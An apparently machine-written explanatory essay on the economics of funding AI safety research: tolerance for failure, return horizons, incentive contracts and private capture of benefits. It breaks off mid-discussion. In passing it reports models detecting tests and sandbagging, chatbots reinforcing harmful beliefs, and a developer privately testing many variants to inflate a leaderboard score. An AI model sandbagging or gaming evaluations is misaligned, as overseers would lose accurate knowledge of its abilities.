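# How funders' tolerance for failure shapes investment in safety and long-horizon AI research

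## What failure, risk and a long horizon mean to a funder

AI safety research is work meant to stop AI systems causing serious harm. Companies, universities, government institutes and charities do this work and need funding for it. Much of it is slow and will probably not work, and even a good result can be hard to sell. Economists who study innovation have long suspected that a funder's response to failure matters under conditions like these. Tian and Wang (2010), in *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, trace the idea to Bengt Holmström, who argued in 1989 that innovation requires exceptional tolerance for failure and that ordinary pay for performance is a poor way to encourage innovation.

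If that is right, more forgiving funders might increase safety research. They might also just increase long-horizon research of every kind, including capability research, which aims to make AI systems more able, whatever the effect on safety. Capability research is not short of money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by more than 100 contributors with Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers, reports that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts, in a year when revenue from the most advanced models grew by over 400%.

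### Alignment, evaluations and interpretability

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The Singapore Consensus glossary includes behaviour, goals and values in alignment, and notes that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. This is partly because behaviour is what people can observe. A system that has behaved well in every test so far might still be pursuing something its developers did not intend.

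Evaluations test what an AI system can do and how it behaves, especially where it could be dangerous. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Others involve people, such as uplift studies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as comparisons of how well people do a task with an AI model and without one, for instance with only an internet search. Nearly every developer now runs evaluations, but their rigour varies widely. Some models show signs of detecting that they are being tested, and a model may then perform below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

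Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. A modern AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which are set by training rather than written by hand, and nobody can tell what they do just by reading them. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a survey of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language processing, distinguishes older methods, which explained a model's output after it was produced, from mechanistic interpretability, which probes the internals directly. The workshop had 11 papers on explaining models in 2026, up from 2 the year before. The survey also reports a proof by Bakman and colleagues that testing a fixed model purely from outside cannot guarantee its alignment once the developer updates it. That is a reason to look inside models, though interpretability may not succeed in showing what is there.

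A team can build a useful evaluation fairly quickly, but finding a way to read a model's intentions from its weights may take many years or turn out to be impossible. Only the second project is clearly exploration, meaning work on an untested approach whose value can be learned only by trying it.

### Whose money it is

A venture capital fund invests other people's money in young companies. The investors who supply the money are its limited partners, and the managers who choose the companies are its general partners. Most of the money in professionally managed funds comes from university endowments, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, according to Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*. The fund takes equity, a share in the ownership of the company, and gets paid when somebody buys that share or the company lists on a stock exchange. Limited partners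 cannot normally withdraw their money on demand, but Tian and Wang note that in most cases the fund must sell its holdings within ten years of its start. Limited partners also expect a high return for waiting, which the venture firm a16z, in *16 Definitions on the Economics of VC* (2016), put at 12 to 15% or more a year if the American stock market returned 7%.

A guidance fund is a Chinese government investment fund that takes equity stakes, often alongside other investors, to develop chosen industries. It usually lasts 10 to 20 years (Kwan, *China's VC/PE Market Transformed by the Rise of State-owned Capital*, 2026) and commonly invests through smaller funds that private investors join. Many guidance funds pay private investors first and the state last, so taxpayers bear losses first. In the largest recent example, the central government put 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) into a national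 fund in December 2025, aiming to mobilise a trillion yuan (Caixin Global, *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries*, 2025). The fund will run for 20 years and must invest at least 70% of its capital in companies at their earliest stages (Xinhua, *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation*, 2025).

Public research agencies spend taxpayers' money too, mostly through grants, which pay for work without giving the agency a stake in it. Britain created one of the more adventurous agencies, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), through the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*. Even so, the Act lets the minister attach conditions to ARIA's own funding, including a condition that it repay the money with interest. According to the Act's official explanatory notes, ministers may also dissolve the agency once ten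 years have passed since the Act.

Philanthropic funders give away the money of a living donor or the income of an endowment. They don't expect grantees to repay it, except in cases of fraud or misuse. But a grant covers a fixed term, and a donor who loses interest can decline to renew it without giving a reason.

The last group is the companies that build AI systems. Their labs pay for research from an internal budget, funded by revenue or by investment in the company as a whole. Because the money stays inside the company, the question of getting it back rarely arises, but managers can move staff and computers to other work at any time without breaking a contract.

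### Four things that sound alike

Tolerance for failure is a funder's willingness to keep supporting people, and not punish them, after an honest attempt fails. It differs from risk appetite, which is how much chance of loss a funder accepts when deciding what to back. People confuse the two because both sound like boldness. Tian and Wang draw the same distinction in a footnote, and add that venture investors probably differ little in their attitude to risk, since a cautious person would not have entered the business.

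Return horizon is how long a funder can wait before it needs a result or its money back. Private capture is the share of a project's total benefit that its funder or developer can keep as income or advantage. If a lab discovers how to detect sandbagging and publishes the method, every other developer can use it, and the lab that paid may keep only a small part of the gain. (The economics of this need separate treatment.)

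Investors can take large risks while tolerating little failure, as venture capitalists do. Over thirty years, about 55% of the startups they backed lost them money, yet Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe them as "remarkably intolerant of early failure". They use staged financing, paying in instalments with the right to stop after each one, and routinely negotiate the power to dismiss management. Because they are quick to withdraw, they can back very risky startups. Large corporations tend to be slower to end failing projects, but they also tend to choose less adventurous ones to begin with.

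A long horizon does not guarantee tolerance for failure either, since a fund can be able to wait twenty years and still be unwilling to lose money. State-owned fund managers in China must preserve and increase the value of state assets, and Kwan finds that many of them stick to safer, later-stage companies to avoid being held responsible for losses. When a company cannot list on time, state funds often feel compelled to enforce a buyback clause, a contract term that makes a company or its founder repurchase the investor's shares if a target is missed. It is unclear whether the new national fund will behave this way. A finance ministry official told Xinhua that it would absorb early-stage risk, and some governments have adopted a liability exemption, which protects officials and fund managers from punishment for investment losses if they followed procedure.

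A fund's horizon also affects its investments before any of them has failed. Barrot (2014) compared venture funds by age and found that those with longer left to run chose younger companies, whose stock of patents then grew significantly more than that of companies with short-horizon backers. This makes tolerance for failure hard to measure. Tian and Wang infer it from how long a venture firm kept funding companies that it eventually wrote off, but a long wait could mean that the investor was forgiving, that the fund had many years left, or that it was slow to notice the company was failing.

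A second problem with that measure is that it tracks only whether the investor keeps the project going, and a funder can close a project while continuing to support the researchers. An agency that stops a hopeless line of work in its second year and then gives the same team another grant has been tolerant in the sense that matters to the team, while one that lets the project run to the end and never funds its members again has not.

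Tian and Wang use "failure" to mean unsatisfactory progress in the innovation process. A safety project that fails this way leaves its funder poorer and its researchers disappointed. When a deployed AI system fails, however, the people hurt are mostly outsiders who never agreed to the risk. The Singapore Consensus describes chatbots that supported vulnerable people in harmful beliefs, in some cases before a suicide, and an Anthropic model that attackers used for a largely automated set of cyberattacks. The case for forgiving failed research does not extend to these failures. The Consensus also judges that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which suggests that in those cases developers lacked sufficient incentive to use them.

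A research failure can become a deployment failure if a team wrongly believes that its test for dangerous behaviour works and a developer relies on that test to release a model. A funder that lets researchers report negative results without penalty makes this somewhat less likely, at least if the researchers know that their result is negative.

### One project, offered to everyone

Suppose a team of interpretability researchers wants seven years of funding and hopes to find a way to detect sandbagging from a model's internals. The chance of success is an undisputed 15%. The project has no product, and if the method works, the team will publish it for anyone to use. If it fails, the project will leave some papers and a few people who know a good deal about which approaches don't work.

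At these odds, researchers who do everything right still fail 85 times in 100. A researcher whose next job depends on the outcome would be sensible to propose something else. Economists have since turned this intuition into a formal model of exploration.

A venture capitalist would want to know what there will be to sell in year seven, and to whom. Even a project with an answer would need high returns. Money that must earn 12 to 15% a year has to grow to between 2.2 and 2.7 times its size over seven years. If the fund invests all the money at the start and 85% of such projects return nothing, each success has to return roughly 15 to 18 times its investment. A ten-year fund would also need to start the project within its first three years to see the result.

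The manager of a guidance fund would need a company to invest in, because a research team without shares has no stake to buy. The manager would likely ask first which office has approved the investment and who is responsible if the state's money is lost.

An official at a public agency like ARIA would probably first ask how valuable success would be. According to the explanatory notes, only a small fraction of ARIA's most ambitious goals are expected to be fully realised, and the agency can count partial solutions and new lines of inquiry as value from a failed project. The official can also consider the whole portfolio. Ten projects with these odds would have about an 80% chance of producing at least one success if their outcomes were independent, so the official would ask whether one success would be valuable enough to justify funding the other nine.

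A philanthropic grantmaker isn't waiting for a sale and would first ask whether the work would happen anyway, because paying for research that a company or a government was about to fund achieves very little. A research director inside an AI company would ask what the team could tell the company about its next model, and how soon, because the company could use the same engineers and computers to build that model instead.

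### The argument under test

The claim that more tolerant funders would produce more safety research rests on four premises.

1. Much safety research is exploratory and slow to pay.
2. Tolerance for failure leads people to attempt such work.
3. Funders differ in the tolerance they practise, and not only in what they profess.
4. The extra exploratory work includes safety research and is not all capability research.

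The first is true of only some safety research. On AI-generated sexual abuse images, for example, the Singapore Consensus describes the science as comparatively mature and the main constraint as getting developers to adopt common standards and safeguards that are hard to remove. A funder's patience with failed experiments would not help much there, but it could help more with a project like the seven-year one.

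Tolerance for failure may make researchers bolder, but Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that a funder committed in advance to not stopping projects early will avoid the most experimental ones, because it could not drop them. If they are right, the same policy could encourage researchers to propose risky work that the funder is less willing to accept.

For the third, a statute or a mission statement is weak evidence. ARIA has legal permission to fail, and officials at the Chinese national fund speak of absorbing risk. To settle the matter, we would need a record of whether people whose projects failed got another grant, kept their post, or had to buy back the shares. Venture capital has a record of this general kind, and Tian and Wang use it in the 2014 version of their paper to show that some venture firms persist with struggling companies longer than others.

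Evidence from other fields helps least with the fourth premise. Tian and Wang count patents and their citations, and Barrot counts patents. A patent on a faster chip and a patent on a method for detecting sandbagging would each count as one patent.

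## Why tolerance of early failure can encourage exploration

A researcher who tries something untested gives up a fairly safe result now for information that might be useful later. Whether that is a good trade depends on the odds of success and how long people can use the information. The researcher's willingness to make it also depends on what happens to them if the first attempt fails. Manso (2011) combined these considerations in a small model in *Motivating Innovation*, and Tian and Wang based their study of venture capital partly on it.

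### A known method and an untested one

In Manso's model, a researcher works for two periods. In each period, the researcher can use a conventional method with a known chance of success, try a new method with an unknown chance, or do no work. Each period ends in success or failure. Economists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, because a gambler facing several machines can learn each machine's odds only by playing it. The researcher exploits by using the conventional method in both periods, and explores by trying the new method first, then keeping it if it succeeds or returning to the conventional one if it fails.

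The choice between a known method and a new one is a dilemma only if the new method is less likely to succeed at first, but a single success would make it look like the better bet. Suppose the known method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 30% chance of being good, in which case it succeeds 80% of the time. Otherwise it is bad and succeeds 10% of the time. Its first try then succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, so trying it once instead of the known method lowers the expected number of successes by 0.19.

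If the first try works, the chance that the method is good rises from 30% to about 77%, and the estimated chance of success on the next try rises to about 64%. If it fails, the estimated chance of success on the next try drops to about 16%, and the researcher returns to the known method. The experiment therefore improves later results only in the 31% of cases where it succeeds, adding about 0.14 of a success in each later period. Averaged over all cases, the gain is 0.31 × 0.14, or about 0.044 of a success per later period.

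With only one later period, as in Manso's model, a gain of 0.044 does not come close to covering a cost of 0.19. The new method would need a first-try chance of about 44% to be worth trying, if a success still raised the estimate to 64%. But suppose that there are more periods, and that after seeing the first result the researcher must choose one method and stay with it. Over four later periods the gain comes to 0.176, so exploring narrowly loses. Over five it comes to 0.22, and exploring wins. (A researcher who could still switch back after a later failure would come out ahead over four.)

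| Later periods | Expected successes, all periods: known method | Expected successes, all periods: new method first | Expected successes, later periods only: known method | Expected successes, later periods only: new method first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.49 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 3.03 | 2.50 | 2.72 |
| 10 | 5.50 | 5.75 | 5.00 | 5.44 |

A period here is the time it takes to find out whether an attempt has worked. For a new evaluation, that might be a few weeks. For the seven-year interpretability project in the previous section, it might be most of the grant, so a ten-year fund would have room for little more than one period.

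Manso points out that a team should be willing to sacrifice more to explore than an individual, because everyone on the team can use what one member discovers. In the example, if five researchers can all switch to the new method once one of them shows that it works, the gain in a single later period is 0.22, which is enough to make exploring worthwhile.

### What the researcher is paid for

These calculations are for a funder who wants as many successes as possible, but the researcher may weigh the methods differently. Suppose the funder sees only the results, not which method the researcher uses, and pays the same bonus for every success. With five later periods, a researcher who explores expects 3.03 bonuses, compared with 3.00 for one who doesn't. Because the difference is only 1%, a slight dislike of risk, or a new method that takes slightly more work, would be enough to make the researcher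 return to the known method.

Suppose the funder wants quick results and doubles the bonus for a success in the first period. Exploring then brings 3.34 bonuses on average and the known method brings 3.50, so the researcher does better by not exploring. If the funder instead pays nothing for the first period and the usual bonus afterwards, exploring brings 2.72 and the known method 2.50. Exploring now pays more because a failure in the first period no longer loses the researcher a bonus, while the information gained is worth as much as before.

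Under this last scheme the researcher would explore even with one later period, since 0.54 is more than 0.50, but total successes would fall from 1.00 to 0.85. A tolerant pay scheme with a short horizon can therefore encourage exploration that leaves the funder worse off. With a long horizon and ordinary bonuses, the researcher is close to indifferent about exploring. To encourage exploration and gain from it, a funder needs both tolerant pay and a long horizon.

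Manso worked out the cheapest contract that gets a researcher to explore when the funder sees only results. It pays nothing for a success in the first period, partly because the known method is the easier way to get one. Waiting a period also gives the funder more evidence, since a success from the new method is more likely to be repeated. The contract pays for two successes in a row and for a success that follows a failure. The second payment gives a researcher whose first attempt went badly a reason to keep working.

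Sometimes the cheapest contract also pays the researcher for failing the first time, because that failure can be the funder's best evidence that the researcher tried something new. In the example, the first attempt fails 69% of the time under the new method and 50% under the old. Two successes in a row are less likely for someone who explores (20%) than for someone who doesn't (25%). Manso calls exploration "radical" when an early failure is a stronger sign of it than two successes in a row. Under this contract, a researcher who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails, and when exploration is radical, even someone who fails twice may earn more than the latter.

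Tolerating early failure could encourage shirking, because a researcher who does nothing fails more reliably than one who works. In the model, large enough rewards for later success prevent this. With five later periods and no pay for the first, a researcher who idles at the start and then uses the known method expects 2.50 bonuses, compared with 2.72 for one who explores. The first period's work is therefore worth doing only if the researcher values avoiding it at less than 0.22 of a bonus. A payment for failure narrows that gap, so the reward for later success has to rise to compensate.

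The threat of dismissal discourages idling, but it also makes the known method more attractive, because that is the surest way to avoid an early failure. Which effect is larger depends on whether the researcher is more tempted to idle or to use the known method. If the known method is the greater temptation, Manso finds that the funder may do best by promising to keep researchers on even when their prospects alone would justify dismissing them.

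A promise to tolerate early failure works only if the researcher believes it. Manso shows that no series of short-term contracts can match the best long-term contract, and that when the new method is burdensome enough for the researcher, short-term contracts cannot induce exploration at all. University tenure is one way around this problem. A philanthropist who intends to support a safety team for seven years but signs for one year at a time has only their reputation to make the promise credible.

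A reputation for tolerating failure can be hard to establish, as one of Manso's examples shows. Bank of America set aside 25 branches for testing new products and gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30% for its experiments. In the first year, only 10% failed. "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted," the team's leader explained. Senior executives considered raising the target to 40%.

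All this assumes that the funder sees only the results, not the work. A funder who can observe the work can pay for it directly, and has less need to infer anything from failures. Manso argues that the same reward structure remains useful unless the funder can observe perfectly what the researcher did. Still, a grantmaker who reads a team's code and notes every month is closer to simply paying people to explore.

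### Whether people respond as the model predicts

A scheme that pays nothing for early success and well for late success could easily fail with real people, who might not work during the first half. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested it on 379 people, most of whom ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. In each period they chose a location, a recipe, a colour and a price, from more than six million combinations. In a letter, the previous manager described a decent strategy in the business district and admitted to never having tried another location. The best location was the school, but it paid off only with large changes to at least two of the other choices.

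Ederer and Manso randomly assigned people to five pay schemes. One group received a fixed wage, and another received half of all profits. A third had an "exploration contract", which paid nothing for the first ten periods and half the profits from the last ten. Two more groups had the same contract, but the experiment would end early for anyone whose profits in the first ten periods fell below a set level. People could reach that level without exploring. In one of these two groups, those who fell short would receive a consolation payment.

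| Pay scheme | People | Choices away from the business district, first ten periods | Ended at the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half of later profits only | 47 | 82% | 80% |
| Half of later profits, with threat of ending early | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with a consolation payment | 78 | 59% | 65% |

The exploration contract, a mixture of the fixed wage and ordinary profit-sharing, produced higher average profits than either, even though people on it earned the least. Average profit per period was 111 francs (the experiment's currency) on the exploration contract, 102 on the fixed wage and 96 on ordinary profit-sharing.

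The fixed wage didn't penalize failure at all, and people on it did explore, but less carefully than those on the exploration contract. Only 55% of them kept good records of what they had tried, compared with 82% on the exploration contract, and they spent 24 seconds on each decision, compared with 31. People on the exploration contract spent significantly longer on their decisions even during the first ten periods, when they earned nothing and models of repeated effort that leave out learning predict they would slack off. This matters to funders because a secure salary that doesn't depend on results also tolerates failure, but here it did noticeably worse than tolerance combined with a later reward.

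The threat of early termination removed most of the benefit. It reduced the share of people who finished at the school from 80% to 45%, and the consolation payment raised it to 65%. The 45% and 65% figures exclude people whose experiment ended early. When Ederer and Manso included all participants, using the choices participants made just after the first ten periods, the harm from the threat was still clear, but the benefit of the consolation payment was no longer statistically significant.

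Ederer and Manso tested whether the exploration contract worked only because people took it as a hint that exploring was a good idea. They showed 70 more people both that contract and ordinary profit-sharing, then had each person roll a die to determine which one they got. The gap was smaller but still large, with 69% of those on the exploration contract and 39% of those on profit-sharing finishing at the school.

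In a second experiment, tolerating early failure mostly led people to stay idle when the untested option was very unlikely to succeed. Thirty people, who knew the odds, chose between staying at home, a mountain that yielded gold half the time, and an unexplored mountain that yielded gold either always or never. When the unexplored mountain had a 35% chance of being rich, 24 of the 30 tried it first on the exploration contract, compared with 9 on ordinary profit-sharing, and the employer's expected profit was slightly higher (91 compared with 87). When the chance was 5%, only 2 tried it on the exploration contract and 17 stayed at home. The employer's expected profit was then 59, compared with 76 with ordinary profit-sharing.

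The seven-year interpretability project had a 15% chance of success, which is closer to the odds for the hopeless mountain than for the promising one. But both mountains offered the same reward for success, whereas people usually justify a long shot in safety research by arguing that success would be worth far more than another routine result.

The sessions lasted about an hour, average earnings in the lemonade experiment were $24, and nobody's career was at stake. Because the pay schemes were randomly assigned, we can be fairly certain that they caused the differences, but much less certain that the differences would be the same size for people choosing what to work on for the next five years.

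### Scientists and startups

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) looked for the same effect among scientists making that kind of choice. In the period they studied, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, appointed biomedical researchers for five years at a time and said it funded people, not projects. Its first review was lenient, and scientists who lost their appointment got two years of funding to wind down. According to MIT News, grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, lasted three to five years, had more specific aims and stopped at once if the agency did not renew them.

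The study tracked the work of 73 scientists from their appointment by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, between 1993 and 1995, through 2006. The main comparison group was 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. A second group was 92 scientists with the NIH's MERIT awards, which go to highly promising projects. Azoulay and colleagues estimated that, relative to the prize winners, a Howard Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%.

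More exploration should produce more papers at the very top and more at the bottom. The Howard Hughes scientists produced more hits, but they also produced more flops, papers that did worse than their earlier work. If the funding had simply made good scientists more productive, there would be no particular reason to expect more flops. The scientists also took up new subjects more often, judging by the keywords attached to their articles.

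Tian and Wang measured a venture firm's tolerance for failure by how long it kept funding ventures it eventually wrote off, using data on 18,546 failed ventures and 4,910 venture firms. They then tested whether, among 1,848 venture-backed companies that later went public, those with a more tolerant lead investor produced more patents. To keep a company's own success from affecting the measure, they used only the investor's record up to the date it first invested in that company.

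A 1% longer wait was associated with about 0.57% more patents a year and about 0.5% more citations for each patent. From this, Tian and Wang calculate that companies backed by a fairly patient investor, who waits 3.4 years before giving up, produce 50% more patents a year than those backed by a fairly impatient one, who waits 1.8. That calculation scales up an effect estimated for small changes. If the effect compounds, as their equation implies, the difference is about 43%. The estimate also depends on including the many companies with no patents. Among companies with at least one, the same comparison gives a difference of roughly 27%, which is still large.

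The effect lasted long after the venture firm had sold its stake, and it lasted longest in companies that had taken venture money in their earliest stages. In the 2009 draft, Tian and Wang suggest that founders adopt their investors' attitude to failure and make it part of the company's culture. That may be right, but the same pattern would also appear if patient investors had picked better companies that stayed better.

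### Finding good people or changing what they do

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chose scientists it expected to do remarkable things, and some of them would have done so on an ordinary grant. To account for this, Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to comparison scientists whose records made them plausible appointees, and measured how each scientist's work changed over time rather than its level. These methods adjust for differences that show up in a track record, but they cannot rule out that the institute's reviewers had noticed something that publications did not yet show, such as a promising line of work that was about to succeed.

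The appointment also combined longer funding, more freedom, a gentler review, advice from eminent scientists, and often more money, so the study cannot isolate how much of the effect comes from tolerating failure. Manso's model suggests that these parts reinforce each other, so there may be no single figure for tolerance alone, but a funder who copied only the lenient review should not expect a 96% effect.

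A Howard Hughes appointment also brings prestige. A later study, which Azoulay co-wrote, compared more than 3,600 papers by 424 Howard Hughes investigators with an equal number by other researchers. As Bob Grant reported in *The Scientist*, papers published just before the appointment received 12% more citations than expected. The appointment could not have improved papers that already existed, so the extra citations seem to reflect the investigators' new status. Prestige probably accounts for some of the increase in highly cited papers, since a modest increase in citations can push a paper into the top 1%. But it doesn't explain why the scientists moved to new subjects, and it should have reduced the number of flops, which rose.

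Tian and Wang face a similar problem, since patient investors may choose more inventive companies. They compared companies backed by the same venture firm at different times, which controls for any lasting skill at picking good companies, and also allowed for the firm's growing experience and expertise. The estimated effect of patience got stronger. They argue that if patience were only a sign of good judgement, its effect should be clearest in ventures with a low risk of failure, where promise turns into patents most easily. Instead, patience mattered most for companies founded in recessions, companies at early stages, and companies in industries such as drugs, where innovation is difficult. It made no difference for companies that first took venture money at a late stage.

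This reply is good but incomplete. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's theory (covered in the discussion of venture capital), tolerant investors choose safer projects, which would be another form of selection. Also, every company in Tian and Wang's final sample went public. An investor who spent years backing ventures that failed would count as tolerant, but the cost of those ventures would not show up in the patents of the companies that survived. The study gives some reason to think that tolerance helps companies that eventually go public, but it doesn't show that tolerant investors get more innovation for each dollar.

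The 2009 draft also found that venture firms with more experience, more industry expertise and more available cash were more tolerant of failure, while past success made no significant difference. A new safety fund with a small endowment may therefore find it harder to tolerate failure than its founders expect.

### The distance from biology and patents to AI safety

Together, the three tests make fairly credible the second premise, that people attempt more untested work when early failure is penalized little and later success is rewarded. The laboratory experiment gives stronger evidence of causation than the two field studies but is less realistic. Both field studies use records that end in 2006, and neither includes AI safety research.

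In Manso's model, everybody can tell a success from a failure, but this is harder in safety research. Biologists can often check a striking result by repeating the experiment, and a patent that nobody cites was probably not very important. A team that claims to detect sandbagging can train a model to sandbag and show that its method catches it, but this doesn't prove that the method would catch a model that had learned to sandbag on its own. If the funder cannot tell whether the method would work in that case, a reward for later success becomes a reward for a convincing demonstration. Manso's model also requires feedback, because researchers need to know how the first attempt went to decide whether to continue. Some safety researchers may not find out for years.

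The value of exploring also depends on how long the information stays useful. In the worked example, exploring is worthwhile only if the funder can use the results for five later periods. A biologist's findings about a protein will still be true in twenty years, but an interpretability team's findings about one AI model design may be of little use if developers move to another. Even a very patient funder would then have only a few periods in which to benefit. This supports tolerance mainly where the lessons are likely to carry over from one generation of models to the next.

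The effect of tolerance also depends on the researcher's safe option. For a biologist on an NIH grant, that is usually more of the same biology. A machine learning researcher who gives up on a risky safety project may move to a less risky one, such as another benchmark, or leave safety for a well-paid job making models more capable. If the researcher would otherwise leave, tolerance could help by keeping them in the field, an effect that neither the model nor the lemonade stand experiment was designed to capture.

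Tolerance for failure does not determine what people explore. The lemonade sellers moved to the school because they could earn more there. The Howard Hughes scientists explored within biomedicine because the institute would judge them as biomedical researchers. Manso notes that a company can implement his contract with share options that take years to pay out and protection for people whose early projects fail. An AI company could offer these terms to all its researchers, including those looking for a faster way to train the next model.

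## Who captures the benefits of safety research

A company that tolerates failure by its researchers still has to choose which projects to fund. If it wants a profit, it will consider private capture, the share of the benefit it can keep. When that share is small, the company may turn down an excellent safety project.

### A good project that a developer turns down

Suppose a safety project costs 10 and has a 20% chance of success. Success would produce a total benefit of 200 across society, so the expected benefit is 0.2 × 200 = 40, four times the cost. A developer must keep at least 25% of the benefit to expect to break even. A developer that would keep only 10% expects to get back 4 for the 10 it spends, so it declines the project.

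The rest of the benefit is a spillover, meaning it goes to people who didn't pay for it. They include rival developers who adopt the method and members of the public who are spared an accident.

Tolerance for failure does not enter this calculation directly, but it might help if researchers who feel secure try better ideas. If that raised the chance of success to 30%, the break-even share would fall to about 17%. A developer that keeps 20% would then fund the project, but one that keeps 10% still would not. For an investor who needs a 12% annual return, a seven-year wait raises the break-even share from 25% to 55%.

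A capability project with the same cost and odds might be worth only 100 in total if it succeeds, but the developer would keep 60% of that. The developer expects an income of 12 and goes ahead, although the expected benefit to society is half that of the safety project. If this developer became more tolerant of failure and changed nothing else, it would probably try more projects like this one. This is a reason to doubt that extra exploration will include much safety research.

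Developers could share the cost. Suppose five of them would each keep 8% of the safety project's benefit. None would pay 10 alone for an expected 3.2, but all would gain by paying 2 each. But a developer that refused to pay would still get its 3.2 if the others went ahead. If one refused, the other four could still proceed at 2.5 each. If two refused, the project would collapse, because the other three would each have to pay 3.33, more than their expected benefit.

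In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that AI safety research is prone to underinvestment. Its benefits can spill over to others, which is more common with intangible assets, such as algorithms, than with other assets. Research also has a large fixed cost, which a developer pays up front however many customers it later serves. When competition divides the market, each developer has fewer sales from which to recover that cost. Trout expects the shortage to be in exploratory research, since companies already work hard on refining established techniques. Many experts doubt that refinement will be enough for much more capable systems.

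### Who gains, and when

Safety research varies a good deal in how much its funder can keep.

| Work | Who gains first | When | What the funder can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on people's ratings | Users of the developer's own model | The next release | A better product |
| Evaluations of reliability | Customers choosing a model | Weeks or months | Fees, or a selling point |
| Evaluations of dangerous abilities | The public | Before or soon after a release | A warning about its own model |
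| Interpretability | Developers able to use the method | Uncertain, perhaps years | Better tools, while rivals lack them |
| Alignment theory | Anyone affected by much more capable systems | Unknown | Mostly reputation |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the biggest commercial success to come out of safety research. People compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used the method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to write as a formula. Part of the motive was safety, because a system with a badly specified goal may do something its designers never wanted.

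By 2022 OpenAI was using the method to make language models follow instructions. People preferred the answers of one model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times larger that was trained without it. ChatGPT, released later that year, also used the method, and Trout describes the method and others derived from it as still central to the most advanced systems.

OpenAI published the method and rivals adopted it, but OpenAI still made a great deal of money from products that used it. A small share of a huge benefit can be enough. If success in the earlier example were worth 2,000 instead of 200, the developer would need to keep only 2.5%. It is therefore hard to judge in advance whether a developer will capture enough of the benefit. In 2017, few people could have predicted how much a method used to teach a simulated robot to backflip would be worth to a software company.

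Evaluations are easier to sell, but the best customer may be the company being evaluated. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that evaluators typically don't earn in proportion to the value they create for others. Once a score is public, every buyer, investor and regulator can use it. An evaluator can earn more by selling services to developers, but this makes it somewhat less independent. Before releasing Llama 4, for example, Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. Singh and colleagues, who documented this, estimated that testing 20 versions would raise the expected best score by about 50 points.

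A result in alignment theory, such as a proof about when training gives a system the goals its designers intended, has no obvious buyer. If the theorists publish it, anyone can use it, and if they keep it secret, other researchers cannot check it. Their employer may attract good staff, but most of the benefit would come from making future systems safer, including those that other companies build.

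Interpretability and alignment theory can both be called "slow to pay", but for different reasons. A patient company might eventually profit from interpretability if it can use the methods to fix its own models. Patience does not help with alignment theory if the company will never collect most of the benefit.

### Work that makes models safer and more capable

Trout points out that safety is often hard to separate from product quality. A company that stopped its models from presenting invented claims as fact would make them safer and win customers who currently find them too unreliable. Trout considers this good news, because companies then have a competitive reason to pay for safety.

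Commercial benefits can lead a developer to fund safety research it otherwise wouldn't, which is good as long as the extra capability does little harm. Suppose a new method would bring the public 200 in safety benefits, of which the developer keeps 5%, or 10. The method would also improve the developer's product, bringing in another 40. With a 20% chance of success, the developer expects 0.2 × 50 = 10, which just covers the project's cost of 10. Without the commercial benefit, it would expect only 2 and would not fund the work.

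But the same method might also help the developer build a more dangerous system sooner, imposing a cost *h* on other people. The expected net benefit to society is then 0.2 × (240 − *h*) − 10, which is negative if *h* is more than 190. The developer still expects to gain 10, however large *h* is, unless it has to pay for the harm.

People who agree about all the technical facts can disagree about *h*, because they can't observe what would have happened without the research. For example, someone who thinks useful chatbots would have arrived at about the same time without learning from human feedback will put *h* near zero, while someone who thinks the method drew in investment and sped up a race between companies will put it much higher.

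A company that tolerates more failure would probably do a lot of this mixed work, since it can call the work safety research and still expect to recover the cost. Counting the projects it labels as safety would then overstate how much its tolerance for failure had helped safety.

### One AI supplier and its customers

Many companies that use AI don't build their own models. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which one provider sells access to a language model and several competing firms build products with it. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies want a chatbot to lower their costs. The chatbot occasionally misbehaves, perhaps by giving unqualified legal advice to someone cancelling a booking. The agency bears the cost of such accidents, and the provider bears none of it directly.

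The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with it over a fee, decides how much safety training to add, and finally competes with the other firms to sell its products. The provider and the firms all try to maximise profit. If the provider trains on *n* examples and a firm adds *k* of its own, the firm has the equivalent of *k* + *n*<sup>ρ</sup> examples. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suit the firm's particular task less well.

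The provider benefits from safety only through its fees. A safer model is worth more to each firm, but bargaining gives the provider only part of that increase, while it pays the full cost of its own training. In Tsoy's equations, if ρ is 0.5, a provider that charges by subscription and gets half of the bargaining surplus collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise the whole industry's profits, provided the firms are still adding data of their own.

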